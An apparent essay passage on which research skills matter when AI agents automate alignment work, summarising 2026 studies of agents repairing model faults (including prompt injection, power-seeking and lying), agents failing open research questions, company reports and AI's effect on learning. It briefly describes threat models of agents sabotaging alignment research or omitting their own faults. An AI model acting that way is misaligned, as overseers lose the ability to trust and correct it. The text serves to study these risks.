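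Several successful researchers lack the formal background that Wentworth's description suggests. Chris Olah has no university degree and did much to create the field of interpretability. Nanda and Evan Hubinger lead research without a doctorate. Yudkowsky did not attend secondary school or university, and Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree. These cases show that a doctorate should not be an entry requirement, and Wentworth agrees. He says the level of ability and knowledge is what matters, and someone once compared the list of subjects he had studied on his own to a home-made doctorate. These researchers are exceptions in their qualifications, but they may still be very talented and have studied for years.

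Wentworth could also say that some of them work on easier problems than the ones he means. Testing his claim would require judges who don't share his views to rate people's progress on hard problems, and then a check of whether technical knowledge predicted those ratings. The MATS ratings come closest to this. The analysis of applications included education among its measures, and none of them strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three rounds. But the fellows had already passed a demanding selection, and most were doing the kind of experimental research that Wentworth thinks requires less technical knowledge.

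## Which of these skills still matter when AI systems do much of the research?

The years of technical study that Wentworth recommends will be worth less if AI systems can do the technical work. Habits of thought likewise matter only for the parts of research that people still do. Two experiments from 2026 suggest which parts those are. AI agents reduced known faults in language models in one experiment, but failed at open research questions in the other.

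### Agents that repair known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in AI models. The faults were flattering users, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, taking power they did not need, lying under pressure, making claims that their sources did not support, showing social bias, revealing private information, exploiting loopholes in their goals, and sounding sure when they did not know.

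For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again. A method scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities or left even one benchmark score unimproved. For all ten faults, the top method also reduced the fault on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

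Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, so they could not find out that one benchmark had failed to improve. The agents also tried about 150 methods per fault, against about four human ideas. Even if the two kinds of idea were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of the 154 would come from an agent about 97% of the time (150/154). The experiment therefore shows how much agents gain from many cheap attempts, but gives little evidence about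 whether they judge a single idea better than a person does. An employer may not care about the difference, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers cost $150.

In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well. Taste in methods seems to add little when a benchmark can sort good methods from bad ones in half an hour. But all the agents had read the same literature, mostly written by people, and they stayed close to it. For example, 98% of their methods against flattery used the same basic technique, which built on an earlier paper. People had also chosen the faults and the benchmarks.

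### Agents that face an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without a benchmark to improve. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the character of the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version, and the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

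The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

They did much worse once those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. With 110 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Steinhardt warns human researchers against the same mistake.

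The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Karnofsky sometimes recommends this, but the agents kept doing it until little of interest remained. Part of the problem was that the AI reviewers listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. In terms of the builder-breaker method, the agents could get objections easily but could not tell which ones required them to start again, so a person supervising them would have to judge that.

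This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, though it found realistic data where the first agent had relied mostly on artificial examples. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts its abilities in AI research, and they planned further experiments with newer models. The failures may therefore not last long.

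### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their own research in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

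OpenAI also counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. These figures mainly cover work to make models more capable. In a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power for this research went to safety work, though The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work.

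Both companies sell these models, so they have a reason to make them look capable, and both want to show that people remain in charge. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic based the newer figures on work records such as internal messages, which should be better evidence than opinions, but the company still decides what to count. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

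Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in a larger dataset of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. This somewhat supports Wentworth's emphasis on technical knowledge, though experts may also bring tasks that are easier to hand over.

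### The case for learning to frame questions

These results fit an argument that the work people do in research will shift towards choosing and framing questions. Its first premise is that AI systems improve fastest on tasks where someone can check their answers, because developers can reward correct answers in training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the task of reproducing published results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the benchmark's maximum score. There is no comparable benchmark for choosing the right research question.

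The second premise is that people are bad at judging work they could not do themselves. Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways in which handing alignment research to AI could go wrong. The agents might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or they might produce research that looks convincing but contains an error that neither people nor agents notice, and people would wrongly trust a more powerful system as a result. This last failure could happen without any bad intent. For example, someone who has never tried to design a truthful reporter for the diamond vault is unlikely to notice that an agent's design only simulates a human observer.

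The organisers of the AFFINE seminar conclude that finding the right questions and stating them clearly will be the decisive skill. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should refine the results. They also warn that some dangerous faults have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, so agents would have no score to improve.

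Noticing confusion would matter for the same reason. The lie detector described earlier was detecting role-play, so an agent told to raise its score might have succeeded without making it any better at recognising lies. To find the problem, somebody had to ask what else should be true if the detector worked, which the score did not test.

However, the argument is weaker than it looks, because its second premise supports practice in judging research more than in framing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If alignment research goes the same way, many researchers will spend their days looking for flaws in agents' work. They will need the breaker's skills and security mindset every day, but will only occasionally need to frame a new question.

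### Could AI systems frame questions too?

The argument doesn't show that framing will remain human work. If someone finds a reliable way to score research questions, developers can use those scores to train models. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that a trustworthy AI judge could similarly provide the reward for research as a whole. In their experiment, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

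Models trained on past results can already predict which of two methods will do better, as an earlier section described. Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose the next step in a research session. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that trend is real, part of research taste is quickly becoming automated. But if many of the sessions came from moments when the person had made a poor choice, a model could win often without having better judgement overall. Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on for a year.

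Chen and colleagues found that agents can be more original than they usually are. When an AI judge rejected methods that were too familiar, the novelty score of the winning method against flattery rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The winning method against power-seeking became similarly novel. In open-ended tests, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. People had also set the question that the agents were answering.

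They propose two projects that would go further. One is to train a model to predict which new faults the next generation of AI systems will have, using earlier generations as examples. The other is to build a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered fault into a full benchmark. If both worked, agents would do part of the job that, according to the argument, is left to people.

A direct test would give researchers and agents the same muddled topic and ask each for the most useful question about it. Judges would rate the questions without knowing who wrote them. Finding out which questions led to useful research could take years. A quicker version would take a model whose training data end before a particular question became important, and check whether the model proposes that question.

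Even if agents passed, people might want to keep doing some of this work themselves. If an AI system chose the questions for alignment research, it would decide which faults in systems like itself to investigate, and a misaligned system could leave out the most important ones. To notice the omission, people would need to know what a good list of questions looks like.

### Learning when AI can do the exercises

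Nanda tells beginners to start by reproducing a published result, which AI now does well. A beginner can therefore use AI to finish the exercise without learning what it was supposed to teach.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had to use Trio, a programming library new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts.

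Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%. The people with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a supervisor of AI agents needs most. The people without AI probably did better on these because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

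Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | Number of people | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
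| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. The people in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write the code, and the two groups differed mainly in the questions they asked afterwards. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more interested to begin with.

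Other experiments show that AI does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. In later tests without AI, these students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on factual and conceptual knowledge, and the advantage lasted at least a week. There was little change in the quality of the essays they wrote unaided, which was the measure of higher-order skills. This result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the students had set out to learn a topic, while the programmers were trying to finish quickly.

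In ordinary schoolwork, people may be more like the programmers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper on school mathematics described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, found changes only in problems that pupils could easily hand to AI. The changes vanished when someone supervised the pupils. Nobody has peer reviewed the paper yet.

There is less evidence about the habits that alignment programmes teach. Programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they less often reached deep focus, broke problems into smaller parts or stepped through code to find a fault. They more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported solving hard problems on their own about as often as before. These are self-reports, but losing deep focus would seriously hinder someone who has to work on an unclear problem for months.

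A learner can reduce the risk by trying the problem first, writing down what she expects, and then asking the AI to explain where she went wrong. This combines productive failure with Nanda's advice on learning from a mentor, and an AI system can answer more questions than a mentor has time for. A fellowship could test this method by randomly assigning fellows to do their early exercises this way or with unrestricted help from AI, then giving everyone a new task without AI. The test would need about 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, and a single recent round of MATS would have been large enough for that.
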